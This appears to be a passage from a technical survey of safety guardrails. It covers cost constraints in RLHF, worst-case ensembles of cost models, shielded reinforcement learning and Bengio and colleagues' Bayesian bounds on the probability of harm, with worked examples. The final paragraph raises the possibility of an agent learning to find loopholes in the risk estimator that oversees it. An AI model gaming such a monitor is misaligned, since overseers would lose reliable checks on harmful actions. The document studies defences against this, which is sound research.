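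*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the problem with averages by comparing whole distributions of cost. Its constraint, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the policy to exceed any given level of cost no more often than a reference policy does. A policy therefore can't compensate for more frequent severe harms by making its ordinary answers look more harmless. In experiments, the method improved harmlessness over methods based on average cost and remained competitive on helpfulness. But if the reference policy produces a severe harm once in 1,000 completions, the constraint allows the new policy to do the same.

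Best-of-n sampling makes it possible to limit each completion separately. Pandit and colleagues propose returning the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y) − d, 0)

where d is now the highest acceptable cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen completion can exceed the limit only slightly. Their training method still limits the average.

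Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also use a cost model in best-of-n, but return to limiting the average cost. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the expected cost meets the limit, then rank completions by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. Their analysis again takes the cost model as given.

### The highest cost in an ensemble

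One way to allow for errors in the cost model is to train several and take the highest cost:

c_max(x, y) = max over k of c_k(x, y)

This is the worst-case rule for rewards with the direction reversed. Because low rewards and high costs are bad, the cautious choice is the minimum reward estimate or the maximum cost estimate. Likewise, an uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward but adds it to the mean cost.

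Suppose five cost models score the friendly paragraph about two drugs at −2.0, −1.8, −2.1, −1.9 and 3.0. The mean is −0.96, so the paragraph counts as safe, but the maximum is 3.0. If only the last model has learned that the combination is dangerous, using the maximum preserves that information. This requires the cost models to share a zero point, which safety labels on individual completions can provide.

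Keeping cost and reward separate could also help with refusals whose usefulness is uncertain. If the reward models give a refusal different usefulness scores but the cost models all rate it harmless, a method that is pessimistic only about cost doesn't penalize the refusal. This advantage disappears if even one cost model gives the refusal a high score because it contains words like "dangerous", since the method uses the highest score from any cost model.

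*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside language. Its agents move through simulated environments with a limited budget for costs such as hitting obstacles. Before each action, four networks called critics predict the total future cost, and the method subtracts the highest prediction from the remaining budget. If the result is negative, the agent becomes less likely to choose that action. With a remaining budget of 5 and predictions of 2, 3, 3 and 7, the result is −2, so the method multiplies the action's weight by e^(−2), reducing it to about 14 percent of its original value. Using the mean prediction, 3.75, would have left the weight unchanged.

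Kwon and colleagues added this shield to an existing method and tested it in five environments. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 while the reward rose from 248 to 324. For a simulated "half-cheetah", the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the reward also fell, from 253 to 154. They suggest that larger prediction errors made the shield too cautious with the half-cheetah. In two navigation tasks, the shielded method had higher costs than the existing method in the first episodes and lower costs afterwards.

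These comparisons test the whole shield, so they don't isolate the effect of taking the maximum. Kwon and colleagues call the maximum a heuristic and don't claim it guarantees safety. In one respect, their problem is also easier than judging completions, because the simulator returns the true cost of each action and the critics can learn from correct values. A cost model for language has to learn from annotators, who may overlook the harm.

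### A bound on the probability of harm

Taking the highest cost lets any member of the ensemble block a completion, however implausible its prediction is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes plausibility into account. The method starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, each of which predicts the probability that an action will cause harm. Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a posterior probability based on the data. A guardrail then blocks an action if any hypothesis that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

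Their simpler rule finds the hypothesis h̃ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses its harm probability as the bound. It assumes independent samples from an unchanging source. Let h* be the true hypothesis, P(h) the posterior of hypothesis h, and q(h) the harm probability it predicts for the action. The proof has three steps:

1. If h* had a prior probability above zero, its posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate. After some point, P(h*) is therefore at least as large as P(h̃).
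2. By the choice of h̃, P(h̃) · q(h̃) ≥ P(h*) · q(h*).
3. Replacing P(h̃) on the left with P(h*) can't make the left side smaller, so P(h*) · q(h̃) ≥ P(h*) · q(h*). Dividing by P(h*) gives q(h̃) ≥ q(h*).

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Reinforcement learning also violates the assumption of an unchanging source, because the policy keeps changing.

The second rule allows for such changes. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

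The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior doesn't increase on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, and the rule keeps that hypothesis.

As an example, consider a completion that says two drugs are safe together, and three hypotheses about the drugs:

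| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real interaction | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Mild interaction | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Severe interaction | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The average harm probability is the sum of the products, 0.0117. The simpler rule selects the severe interaction, which has the largest product, and gives a bound of 0.9. Under the second rule, the bound is 0.9 if α is at most 0.01. If α is slightly higher, the severe interaction no longer counts as plausible and the bound falls to 0.02.

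The choice of α depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, 95 percent confidence requires α to be below 0.0167, and setting it to 0.015 gives a bound of 0.02 on the probability of harm. For 99 percent confidence, α has to be below 0.0033, which raises the bound to 0.9. A developer who blocks completions when the bound exceeds 5 percent would allow this one at 95 percent confidence but block it at 99 percent.

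An ordinary ensemble would probably miss the severe interaction. If each member represents one hypothesis sampled from the posterior, an ensemble of five has only about a 5 percent chance of including it, and a 95 percent chance requires 299 members. Taking the highest cost across members doesn't help if none of them represents the interaction.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simple game. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. An option's average reward depends on which features are valuable, and there are 1,024 hypotheses about which ones are, all equally likely at the start. An unusually high reward causes an explosion and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. This imitates situations where the goal conflicts with safety, such as when a company's most profitable actions are also dangerous.

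They ran 10,000 games for each combination of guardrail and harm limit. With α near zero, the second rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed about as well as the guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. The simpler rule, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was about as cautious as the second rule with a low α.

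The guarantee therefore requires a very small α, even in a small problem. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so 90 percent confidence requires α below about 0.0001, and the theorem gives no guarantee above about 0.001. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent.

A guardrail given the true hypothesis also allowed many explosions when the limit on the probability of harm was 10 percent per action. If each of the 25 actions had a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be 93 percent.

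### When every hypothesis is wrong

The guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 90 percent of the time, or 10 percent of the time. Three more heads than tails make the first hypothesis 729 times as likely as the second, and three more tails than heads do the opposite. As the tosses continue, the posterior repeatedly swings between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

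In the drug example, a developer might never have considered a severe interaction. The highest remaining harm probability is then 0.02, even if the true probability is 0.9, and no choice of α changes this. An ensemble has the same problem if all its cost models miss the interaction.

For a single completion, the bound holds if at least one plausible hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the completion would actually cause, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. A badly flawed cost model could therefore provide a valid warning about one dangerous answer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a hypothesis will remain plausible as data accumulate, because its other mistakes will lower its posterior.

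The data can also fail to distinguish actual harm from recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one about what actually happens and one about what gets recorded. Both make the same predictions as long as the recording process works, but if it fails, the data favor the second. Similarly, if annotators overlooked a dangerous drug combination in an answer, their labels would count as evidence that the answer is harmless.

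They list several obstacles to using the method in practice. Calculating the posteriors and finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis may take too much computation, and a complete hypothesis about the world may be too large to work with. Simple hypotheses that fit the data could also predict harm from harmless actions, making the guardrail too cautious. As one possible remedy, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior.

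Neural networks would probably have to estimate the bound, which introduces errors that the theorems don't cover. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which would be the same problem as overoptimizing a reward model.
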